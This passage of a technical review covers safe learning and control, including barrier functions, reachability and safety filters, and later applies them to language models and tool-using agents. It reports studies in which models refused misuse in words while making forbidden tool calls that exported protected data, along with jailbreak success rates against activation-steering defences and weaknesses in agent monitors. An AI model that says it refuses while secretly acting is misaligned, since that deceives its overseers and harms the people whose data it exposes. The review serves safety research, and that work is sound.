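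*Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) gives the general version. If $V$ falls throughout a region for every model error within the confidence bounds, that region lies inside the true region of attraction with at least the probability that the bounds hold. If the bounds don't hold, the agent's limit can be too high. For example, if the lean actually grows by 40% per step, the true limit is 2.5 degrees, and an agent that relies on its limit of 3.33 degrees will let the pole fall.

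### Learning without leaving the region

The agent can collect data to enlarge the region it relies on, if it can do so safely. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) presents an algorithm that learns the region through experiments on the real system and, with high probability, stays inside the region while doing so. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that also improves the policy as it learns the region.

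The agent starts with a rough model of the machine and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. It also starts with a policy that works in a small region around the goal. It then repeats five steps.

1. It adjusts the policy to reduce the estimated long-run cost, with a penalty wherever $V$ might not fall by enough in the worst case.
2. It certifies a region. It looks for the largest $c$ such that, wherever $V(x) \le c$, the policy reduces $V$ even in the worst case that the confidence bounds allow. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of them and requires an extra margin of decrease. A Lipschitz bound determines how large this margin must be to cover the states in between.
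3. It finds the combinations of state and action after which the next state would still be inside the region, again in the worst case.
4. It picks the combination whose result it is least sure of, steers the machine to that state and tries the action. The certified policy serves as a backup.
5. It adds the result to the model, which narrows the bounds and may enlarge the next region.

The action in step 4 doesn't have to be sensible. Suppose the agent has certified leans of up to 3.33 degrees. At 2 degrees it can safely push the pole 0.6 degrees the wrong way, because even at 30% growth the lean reaches only 3.2 degrees. At 3 degrees the lean might grow to 3.9, so in any experiment the agent has to push the pole back by at least about 0.6 degrees. If the results show that growth is between 15% and 25%, the certified region expands to 4 degrees.

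Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every region the agent certifies during the run lies inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the machine out of that true region. An idealized version of their method also eventually explores about as much as an agent that knew from the start, to within a small error, how actions change $V$ in the states it can safely visit.

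The proof assumes that the machine and the policy both respond gradually to changes, with known Lipschitz bounds, because in a discontinuous system a slight change of policy can drastically change behaviour. It also assumes that the confidence bounds hold everywhere at once. With a Gaussian process, this again requires a limit on the norm of the unknown function, which Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to obtain. The agent must also observe the whole state, and someone must supply the initial policy and the Lyapunov function.

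Finding a Lyapunov function is hard in general, but for physical machines, energy is often a natural candidate. Another candidate is the total future cost of following the policy. If every state except the goal has a positive cost, this total falls with each step because it no longer includes the cost of the state the agent just left.

In the experiment, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum upright using a motor too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The agent's initial model assumed too low a mass and ignored friction, so its first policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, its neural network policy performed much better, the certified region was far larger, and the pendulum had never fallen.

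This demonstrates the idea well, but the researchers fixed the confidence multiplier at 2, as in the quadrotor experiments. That limits the risk of error at each grid point but not across the whole grid. The grid is manageable for the pendulum, which has only two variables (its angle and how fast it is turning). For machines with many variables, the grid becomes too large, as does SafeOpt's list of settings.

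### Keeping expected cost under a limit

Many tasks have no single goal state, and some harm is acceptable in small amounts. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses Lyapunov functions for constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent has its usual objective but also incurs a separate cost, $d(x)$, in undesirable states. The expected total of this cost must not exceed a limit $d_0$.

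The standard approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent incurs the second cost, and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The final policy meets the limit if training converges. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), a follow-up that extends Chow's method to continuous actions, points out that the policies before convergence are not guaranteed to meet it. This matters for an agent that learns in deployment, because it acts on those policies while it learns.

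Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function $L$ that works like a budget. In each state, $L(x)$ is the amount of the second cost that the agent may still expect to incur. It has to satisfy

$$d(x) + \mathbb{E}[L(x')] \le L(x), \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0,$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $x_0$ the starting state. What the agent spends now, plus the average budget it will have afterwards, must not exceed its present budget. A policy that obeys this rule in every state keeps its expected total cost below $d_0$, so the agent can check a limit on a whole task one step at a time.

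The algorithm builds the budget from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose a robot's baseline crosses three obstacles on average during a 100-step trip, and the limit is five. The algorithm can spread the two spare crossings evenly over the trip, so a new policy may add 0.02 expected crossings at each step. It then finds the best policy within that budget, makes it the new baseline and repeats the process. If the calculations are exact, every policy in the sequence meets the limit and none performs worse than the one before, though the sequence may stop before it reaches the best possible policy.

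The researchers tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to reach a destination quickly and cross at most five obstacles on average. When they gave the algorithms a full description of the grid, their method, safe policy iteration, met the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. The penalty method often came close to the best possible result but broke the limit when there were many obstacles. Other methods stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline.

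In a second test, the agents had to learn about the grid by trial and error, using neural networks. Once the Lyapunov-based learners found a policy that met the limit, all their later policies met it too. But they started from random policies instead of safe ones, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have avoided harm from the beginning.

A limit on expected cost is much weaker than a ban on catastrophe. A robot that avoids every obstacle on 97.5% of its trips and spends 200 steps on obstacles in the other 2.5% averages five steps on obstacles per trip. For the office agent, suppose that deleting the customer database has a cost of 1 and that the limit is 0.01 per task. A policy that deletes the database in one task in 100 meets the limit, but it will almost certainly delete the database within 1,000 tasks.

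Chow and colleagues also describe how to limit the probability of ever entering a hazardous state. They add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a hazardous one, so that only the first visit counts towards the limit. This removes the problem of averages within a task, but the agent gets a new allowance of risk with each new task. To limit the total risk, it would have to treat its whole deployment as one task. It would also need a good estimate of a very small probability, and if it has never seen a command destroy anything, an estimate based on its data would put that command's risk at zero.

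### Correcting an action as little as possible

The Lyapunov condition is also stricter than safety requires. Because $V$ has to fall at every step, the policy can't let the pole tilt from 1 degree to 2, even though both angles are safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) describes a less restrictive tool, which lets the agent do anything that keeps it inside the safe set.

Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, and let $\dot h(x,u)$ be the rate at which the margin changes under the control $u$. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available control satisfies

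$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with the margin. The agent may therefore use up its margin quickly when it has plenty, more slowly near the boundary, and not at all on it. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays in a set if the margin never shrinks on the boundary. The newer condition with $\alpha$ applies throughout the set, which gives a controller time to react.

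To choose an action, the controller takes whatever the policy proposes, $k(x)$, and finds the closest control that meets the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, $h$ is its distance from the wall in metres, and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. Its speed in metres per second may be at most half that distance. If its policy proposes 3 metres per second when the wall is 10 metres away, the controller changes nothing. When the wall is 4 metres away, the controller reduces the speed to 2 metres per second. The policy can be a neural network that is still learning, because the correction doesn't depend on how the policy produced the action. The controller is one kind of safety filter, a component that checks each proposed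 action before the agent takes it.

The robot in this example can change speed instantly, but a real car can't. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it will crash even if it brakes immediately, so its distance from the wall is the wrong barrier function. Ames and colleagues show how to build a better one from a fallback action such as braking. For each state, they calculate the smallest distance from the wall that the car would reach if it braked from then on. Here, that is the current distance minus the stopping distance, or −10 metres.

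*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines both tools in one quadratic program. In cruise control, a Lyapunov function represents the goal of reaching the driver's chosen speed, and a barrier function represents the requirement to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. When the two conflict, the program relaxes the speed condition and keeps the distance condition.

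Barrier conditions also drive a machine back into the safe set if noise or an error in the model pushes it out. That helps when a brief excursion does no lasting harm, as when a car gets slightly too close to the one in front, but it doesn't help once a robot has hit a wall.

### Barriers inside a language model

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token the model reads or writes. These numbers, called hidden states or activations, make up the model's internal state. In 2026, two groups treated changes in these numbers as the motion of a machine and used barrier functions to control them.

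*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method meant to stop a model from writing harmful text. Nobody can write down which hidden states are dangerous, so the researchers learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states from examples. They run the model on safe and unsafe responses and record the hidden states at its twentieth layer. They label every token in an unsafe response as unsafe, even the harmless words. They train small neural networks to give positive values to safe states and negative values to unsafe ones.

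When the model writes a new response, these networks act as barrier functions. If a hidden state falls on the wrong side of the boundary, BarrierSteer moves it towards the safe side without changing the model's weights, and changes the state's path as little as the barrier condition allows. The default version merges several barriers into one and solves the quadratic program with a formula, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needs correcting.

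The researchers tested BarrierSteer on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They used nine known ways of tricking a model into harmful answers and one attack that adapts to the defence. The table shows results with and without BarrierSteer.

| Model | Known attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
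|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The results for the nine known attacks are impressive, but the researchers had used the same methods, with different harmful requests, to produce the training data. The adaptive attack, which they kept out of training, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. The paper says the models stayed as useful as before, which is true of three of them, but the smallest solved only about half as many maths problems.

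Stronger corrections make the model safer but less useful. On Qwen, increasing the correction strength a hundredfold cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition under an approximation of how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. They acknowledge that this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned boundary and covers hidden states, not the generated text. If the networks classify a dangerous hidden state as safe, BarrierSteer does not correct it.

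Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address a different weakness. An earlier barrier method kept a model's toxicity score below a threshold but let it come arbitrarily close, so a small error could push it over. Their filter, from October 2026, uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the score approaches a set margin from the threshold. If $h$ is the distance to the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, one version is

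$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

With a margin of 0.1, $V$ is about 0.4 at a distance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101, so keeping $V$ finite keeps the score outside the margin. The filter keeps $V$ finite by changing the model's representation of the first token, which influences that of the last token through attention.

The researchers tested the filter on a toy model with two tokens and one attention head. Each token was a point on a circle, and the "toxicity" of the second was how far it pointed away from a fixed safe direction. In 150 trials, the filter's median closest distance to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the earlier method. Neither method let toxicity cross the threshold.

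However, the new filter's corrections were about 56 times as large on average, and 1.3% of trials breached the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that these breaches occurred because the simulation made corrections at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous corrections. When they added disturbances designed to cause failure, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials at a moderate strength and 65% at twice that strength, compared with 55% and 78% for the earlier method. They make no claims about deployed language models.

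### From text to tool calls

Both methods enforce a learned boundary, one on a hidden state and the other on a toxicity score. Neither models how the language model's tool calls affect a database.

A model may refuse a request in words and still carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time simulated tools and tried to persuade the models to misuse them. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also called the tools to look up and export the protected data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized, about 4,500 attempts produced 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden tool call.

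A boundary around text could also miss a destructive command because it looks ordinary. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes this point about Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content. The model's verdict on a command to erase a whole disk depends on the surrounding words, not on the command being irreversible. The command that wiped Grigorev's course platform looked like a routine clean-up.

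Robotics offers a way to use a language model without certifying it. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which the model sets goals every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. If the model's errors are small enough and the controller can tolerate them, the machine should stay close to its intended state. Du and Chan nevertheless say the field's main theoretical gap is the lack of Lyapunov-based proofs for such systems.

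An office agent usually has no such controller beneath it. Some of what it manages does behave like the pole. A server's backlog of requests, for example, grows by itself when customers' programs keep retrying, and a Lyapunov function could show how large a backlog the server can still clear. But barrier functions of the kind that Ames and colleagues describe need a margin that shrinks gradually enough for a controller to react. Three copies of a company's customer database don't provide such a margin, because a single command can delete all three.

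## Reachability analysis and safety filters

A barrier function has to be found before it can be used, whereas reachability analysis computes the safe set directly. It starts from the failure states, such as every state in which a car is touching a wall, and works backwards. It finds the states from which the car will hit the wall one step later whatever the driver does, then the states that lead unavoidably to those, and so on until another step adds no new states. The result, the backward reachable set, contains every state from which no policy can prevent failure. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, which excludes the speeding car ten metres from a wall even though it is still undamaged.

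It's easy to find some safe set. A robot in an empty room, for example, can stay safe by never moving. It's much harder to find a safe set large enough to be useful. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), describes early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### The value function

Let $g(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, for example the distance to the nearest wall, with negative values for failure. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur from $x$ onwards if the agent acts as well as possible and everything uncertain turns out as badly as possible:

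$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, g(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and the disturbance $d$ is anything the model doesn't specify, such as wind or worn brakes, within stated limits. The analysis models the disturbance as an opponent. This approach goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs replaced the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer can get. Similarly, the value function measures how safe the agent is, rather than only whether it is safe.

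A computer finds $V$ by working backwards from a final step $H$:

$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\right\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x),$$

where $f(x,u,d)$ is the state that follows when the agent applies the control $u$. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one from the next state onwards, whichever is lower. As the computer adds more steps, the values settle down to $V$. The largest safe set consists of all states where $V(x) \ge 0$, and the best fallback policy, $\pi^*$, always picks the control that keeps $V$ as high as possible in the worst case.

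### A car and a wall

Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, each step lasts one second, and the margin is the distance to a wall. A stationary car $D$ metres away has a value of $D$. A car moving at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres while it stops, so its value is $D - 2.5$. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 7.5 metres in its first second of braking and slows to 5 metres per second, so its value is $D - 7.5 - 2.5 = D - 10$. Two more steps of the recursion give $D - 22.5$ at 15 metres per second and $D - 40$ at 20. The distances subtracted from $D$ match the usual formula for stopping distance, $v^2/2a$.

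Now suppose the road may be wet, so the brakes can slow the car by anywhere from 4 to 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is 45 metres from the wall, its value is 5 under the original model and −5 under the cautious one. The car is therefore in the safe set under the original model, but under the cautious model it may already be too late to stop before the wall.

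If an engineer assumes the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and it can actually manage only 4, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts braking at the last permitted moment hits the wall at about 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. If the engineer assumes 4 and the car can manage 5, it stays 10 metres further from the wall than it needs to at 20 metres per second, and 22.5 metres further at 30. On ice that reduces braking to 2, the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and neither safe set is valid. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe a safety guarantee as a statement about particular operating conditions, and reject the common complaint that such guarantees promise absolute safety.

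### The three parts of a filter

A safety filter consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. The monitor works out where the proposed action could lead and checks whether the agent would still be in the safe set. The fallback policy, which here is full braking, can keep the agent in the safe set from any state inside it. The simplest rule lets an action through if it passes the check and otherwise substitutes the fallback action:

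$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A car with good brakes is 45 metres from the wall and moving at 15 metres per second. If its policy chooses to hold that speed for a second, the car would be 30 metres away with a value of 7.5, so the filter allows it. If the policy chooses to accelerate to 20 metres per second over that second, the car would be 27.5 metres away with a value of −12.5, so the filter brakes.

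An agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because at each step either its own action has passed the check or the fallback action keeps it inside. As with a barrier function, this holds however the agent chooses its actions, so the policy can be untrained or explore at random. The engineer can also design the filter without knowing the agent's task. If the filter uses the largest safe set, it blocks only actions that would leave that set, so the best policy behind the filter performs as well as the best policy that is safe on its own.

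A policy that repeatedly drives the system to the edge of the safe set makes the filter switch on and off rapidly, which causes jerky motion. A smoother approach is to pick the permitted action closest to the proposed one, as barrier-function controllers do. When the value function is smooth enough, it can serve as the barrier function.

### Learning the model in flight

A safety filter is only as reliable as its model, which an agent can improve as it learns in deployment. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), by Akametalu and colleagues, combines reachability analysis with Gaussian processes. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a longer paper by Fisac, Akametalu and much of the same team, extends this work. It splits a machine's motion into a known part and an unknown disturbance that depends on the machine's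 state.

1. The engineer supplies a rough model and generous limits on the disturbance. A computer calculates the value function, the safe set and the fallback policy.
2. The learner controls the machine inside the safe set. The fallback policy takes over at the boundary.
3. The system records the difference between the motion it predicted and the motion it measured.
4. A Gaussian process turns these differences into new limits on the disturbance in every state, and the computer recalculates the safe set. This can take seconds or minutes.
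5. Between recalculations, the system keeps checking whether recent measurements fit the current limits. If the probability that the limits are right falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even well inside the safe set.

The last step matters because a model's errors can become obvious too late. A car moving at 20 metres per second can still stop if it detects its weak brakes 60 metres from the wall, but not if it detects them at 40 metres.

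Fisac and colleagues prove that the fallback policy can keep the machine in the safe set even if the model is wrong in some states. $V$ falls to zero at the edge of the set, so to leave, the machine has to pass through every value of $V$ between its current one and zero. If, for just one of those values, the limits on the disturbance are correct at every state where $V$ has that value, the fallback policy can stop $V$ from falling below it.

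Ideally, the system would track the probability that at least one such line exists. This was too slow to be practical because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The experiments instead used a faster check based only on the machine's current state. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the fallback policy keeps $V$ from falling at that moment, which is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole flight. The limits, like those in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment, were set to hold with 95% probability in each state separately, not in all states at once.

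### Three flights

The researchers tested the method on quadrotors that were learning to follow a changing target height in a room 2.8 metres high.

In the first test, the learner started with all its parameters at zero, so the drone fell until the filter applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. This repeated until, after about 40 seconds, the learner climbed towards the target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, including dips to 10 centimetres above the floor. The drone never crashed, but the filter slowed the learning, because data collected while the fallback policy is flying give little information about what the learner's own commands would have done.

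The second test began with a hand-tuned learner and let the system revise its safe set. After 10 seconds of data, the system calculated a new set that was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the predicted limits, and the live check repeatedly stopped it from descending. With 20 seconds of data, the system calculated a set between the first two in size, and the drone resumed following its target without further interventions of this kind.

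In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for. With the live check, the drone detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed away from it for the rest of the flight, whereas without the check it hit the ground repeatedly.

The fan test is the most persuasive of the three because it compares the method with and without the check under a hazard nobody had modelled. But the fan's effect grew as the drone descended, so it was detectable before the drone reached the floor. A sudden hazard would give no such early sign. The system also had the drone's exact position from motion-capture cameras, which is rarely available outside a laboratory.

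### Too many variables

The drone's safe set involved only two variables, height and vertical speed, because a separate controller handled sideways motion. An exact calculation covers the states with a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid needs 10,000 points for two variables, a trillion for six, and $10^{24}$ for the twelve that describe a drone's full motion. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about six continuous variables.

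Engineers can avoid the grid by accepting a smaller safe set. In model predictive shielding, the monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the simulation reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, without a failure on the way. For the car 45 metres from the wall, accelerating for one second and then braking would take 57.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the action without calculating $V$. The agent can then use the fallback policy, because the monitor confirmed at the previous step that it would work from the current state.

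This kind of filter is more restrictive when its fallback policy is poor. For example, if a car's filter can only brake, it will block actions that would be safe if it could also swerve.

If the model is uncertain, the monitor has to check more than a single simulated future. It calculates the forward reachable set, which contains every state the machine could reach under the plan, and requires the whole set to stay clear of obstacles. This is much easier than finding every state from which some policy could avoid failure, because the monitor only has to follow one plan from one starting point.

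### Learned safety critics

Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate how dangerous each state or action is. In deep reachability, the network learns to satisfy the recursion for $V$. Because the margin $g$ is a number, the network can learn from near misses, whereas a critic that learns only whether a failure happened needs actual failures.

Hsu and colleagues say neural critics have been useful in practice but warn that filters built on them have no guarantees. If a network overestimates $V$ by 6 metres for the car on the wet road, a value of −5 becomes 1, and the filter lets the car drive on. Some researchers have derived probabilistic guarantees for learned value functions, but these allow some fraction of errors.

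Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and try to make it err on the side of caution. During training, an extra term raises the estimate for actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the danger of actions that the policy favours but the agent has rarely tried.

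Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat V_C\right),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode, $\hat V_C$ is the rate in the previous round of training, and $\gamma$ determines how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, an action passes if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. The threshold tightens as failures become more common.

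The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and performed the tasks about as well or better. The average failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. Even with a permitted rate of zero, the agents failed quite a few times, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say such failures are unavoidable for an agent that learns about failure only by failing. In the car task, starting the critic off with 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

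The paper also offers a bound on the probability of failure after each update. The bound starts from the permitted rate, adds an allowance for sampling error and a penalty for changing the policy, and subtracts a credit for the critic's overestimates. It holds with high probability. The penalty is

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C.$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy could change the risk in the worst state. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, and the paper can only limit it to at most 2. With the settings from the experiments ($\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$), the penalty is then about 2,800. The credit for overestimates can cancel only a small part of that, since the critic's estimates can't exceed 1. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so an upper limit in the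 thousands guarantees nothing, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

Halving the number of crashes is valuable when a crash takes a few hours to repair, but it helps little when the first failure is permanent.

### A language model that steers a robot

A filter that doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action should also work for a language model. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*. They used GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, which steered a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, and a real JetRacer, a model car. The researchers had no equations for how either machine moves, so they first recorded 600 steps of noisy driving data in an empty space. The system then repeated a five-step procedure.

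1. GPT-4o receives a text prompt with the robot's position and direction, its distance readings and the distance to the goal. It replies with speeds and turning rates for the next three steps, or five for the JetRacer.
2. If an obstacle is near, the filter calculates the forward reachable set for this plan. It fits a simple model to the recorded data and enlarges the result to allow for noise and for errors in the model.
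3. If the set touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the speeds and turning rates to move the set away.
4. If it can't find a safe plan within one time step, the robot falls back on the last plan that passed, which ends with the robot at a standstill.
5. The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, and the cycle begins again.

The TurtleBot3 had no collisions in any of the reported configurations, which had three or five obstacles and plans of three to ten steps. The JetRacer also reached its goal without hitting anything. Checking a plan took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, and GPT-4o could produce at most about 1.5 plans per second, so the filter wasn't the main bottleneck. The researchers also tried a filter that looks only one step ahead. It needed a margin of half a metre around obstacles, compared with 10 centimetres for their own filter, and some runs still ended in a collision.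 The paper doesn't report how many runs there were, so the absence of collisions is encouraging but doesn't show how rare they are.

The filter made the robot safe but did not make it good at its task. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how well GPT-4o steered, and with some prompts it failed to plan a route. The researchers also had to specify a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, because otherwise the model tended to output zero.

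Hafez and colleagues' proof has the same structure as the argument for the ideal filter. The robot starts in a safe state, and at each step it has either a new plan that passed the check or an old one that brings it safely to a stop. The proof assumes that the robot's motion changes smoothly with its state and controls, that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always brake to a stop and stay there. It also needs a Lipschitz bound on the motion, which the researchers estimated from their recordings. As with safe Bayesian optimization, the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low.

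These are reasonable assumptions for a slow robot in a room full of boxes. The filter only has to predict what the robot will do once it receives a command, not which command GPT-4o will choose, which is hard to predict. The wheels respond the same way whether the command came from a person, a conventional program or a language model. The robot also moves the same way everywhere in the room, so data from an empty space still apply next to an obstacle, and the researchers could collect them without risking a collision. An office agent's actions lack this regularity, so 600 recorded tool calls may be almost no help in predicting what an unfamiliar command will do.

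## Safety filters for tool-using agents

No equations of motion describe what an unfamiliar command will do to a database, so a filter for tool calls needs another source of predictions. Even so, two research groups have tried to apply reachability analysis to language model agents. One trains a small language model in a simulator to recognize when failure is coming and choose a different action. The other reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts and uses ordinary logs to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

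### A guard trained on simulated outcomes

Most guardrails for language models check each output before it is sent and block it if it looks dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that blocking an output doesn't help a car that is already speeding towards an obstacle. The paper's guard, ReGuard, is a safety filter with its own fallback policy.

ReGuard reads a text description of the situation, which is about 370 tokens long in the driving test. The safety margin $g$ still comes from the simulated world. For driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for shopping, it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart.

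A Llama model with a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, learns from simulated attempts. For a situation $z$ and an action $a$, it learns to estimate $Q(z,a)$, the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes $a$ and then does everything it can to stay safe. Training pushes the estimate towards

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s') + \gamma \min\left\{g(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right\},$$

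where $s'$ is the next state of the simulated world and $z'$ is the situation as the model then sees it. This is the earlier recursion for the safety value function, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that helps training converge. The same estimates provide both the monitor, which intervenes when $Q$ is not positive, and the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest $Q$.

In the driving test, the model chose at each step whether to steer left, right or straight on. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similarly trained policy with full access to the car's true state succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, succeeded in 31.7% of runs.

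ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its driving because it overestimated the fallback policy's ability to rescue the car. The monitor correctly passed 99% of the actions that the fallback policy could recover from, but caught only 56% of those that the policy could not recover from.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other Llama models, and compared it with a monitor trained to detect only whether the next step would cause a crash. That monitor could only respond by stopping the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate, but the models reached the goal no more often with it than without it. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, even though that policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it did all the steering, because the monitor often detected the crash too late for the policy to steer away. The monitor has to intervene while the fallback policy can still work, which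 is why ReGuard learns both together.

In the shopping test, which is closer to office work, an agent had to get a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the Llama model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. The two-cart difference is very weak evidence that ReGuard does better than the Llama model.

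In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to another language model that played the driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so this part of the test measured how well it could persuade a driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

The main obstacle to using ReGuard elsewhere is that training needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge. For the office agent, the simulator would have to detect that a deleted table was the last copy, or that a merge had mixed up two customers' records, which is harder than checking a budget. Like other learned safety critics, ReGuard also doesn't guarantee safety.

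### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that offers a guarantee without a simulator. The filter uses an abstract state in place of the whole transcript. This state is a short list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "an irreversible call has already run". Four predicates give at most 16 abstract states.

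Each action is a type of tool call. An engineer can subdivide these types by their arguments, for example by separating deletions inside a protected folder from deletions outside it. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. The filter is a table that lists the permitted actions for each abstract state, always including HALT.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions.

1. Once the abstract state and the action are known, the rest of the transcript gives no further information about the next abstract state. This is the Markov property from the standard model of reinforcement learning, applied to the short list of facts.
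2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
3. HALT always works and is always safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent chose it.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The second is harmless, since treating reversible damage as permanent only makes the filter more cautious. The third is false for an agent halfway through moving a database, and ReGuard is designed to avoid it. The fourth is reasonable for a file system, which handles a deletion the same way whoever requests it, but less so for colleagues who might answer a person's email and ignore an agent's.

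### Calculating the risk from logs

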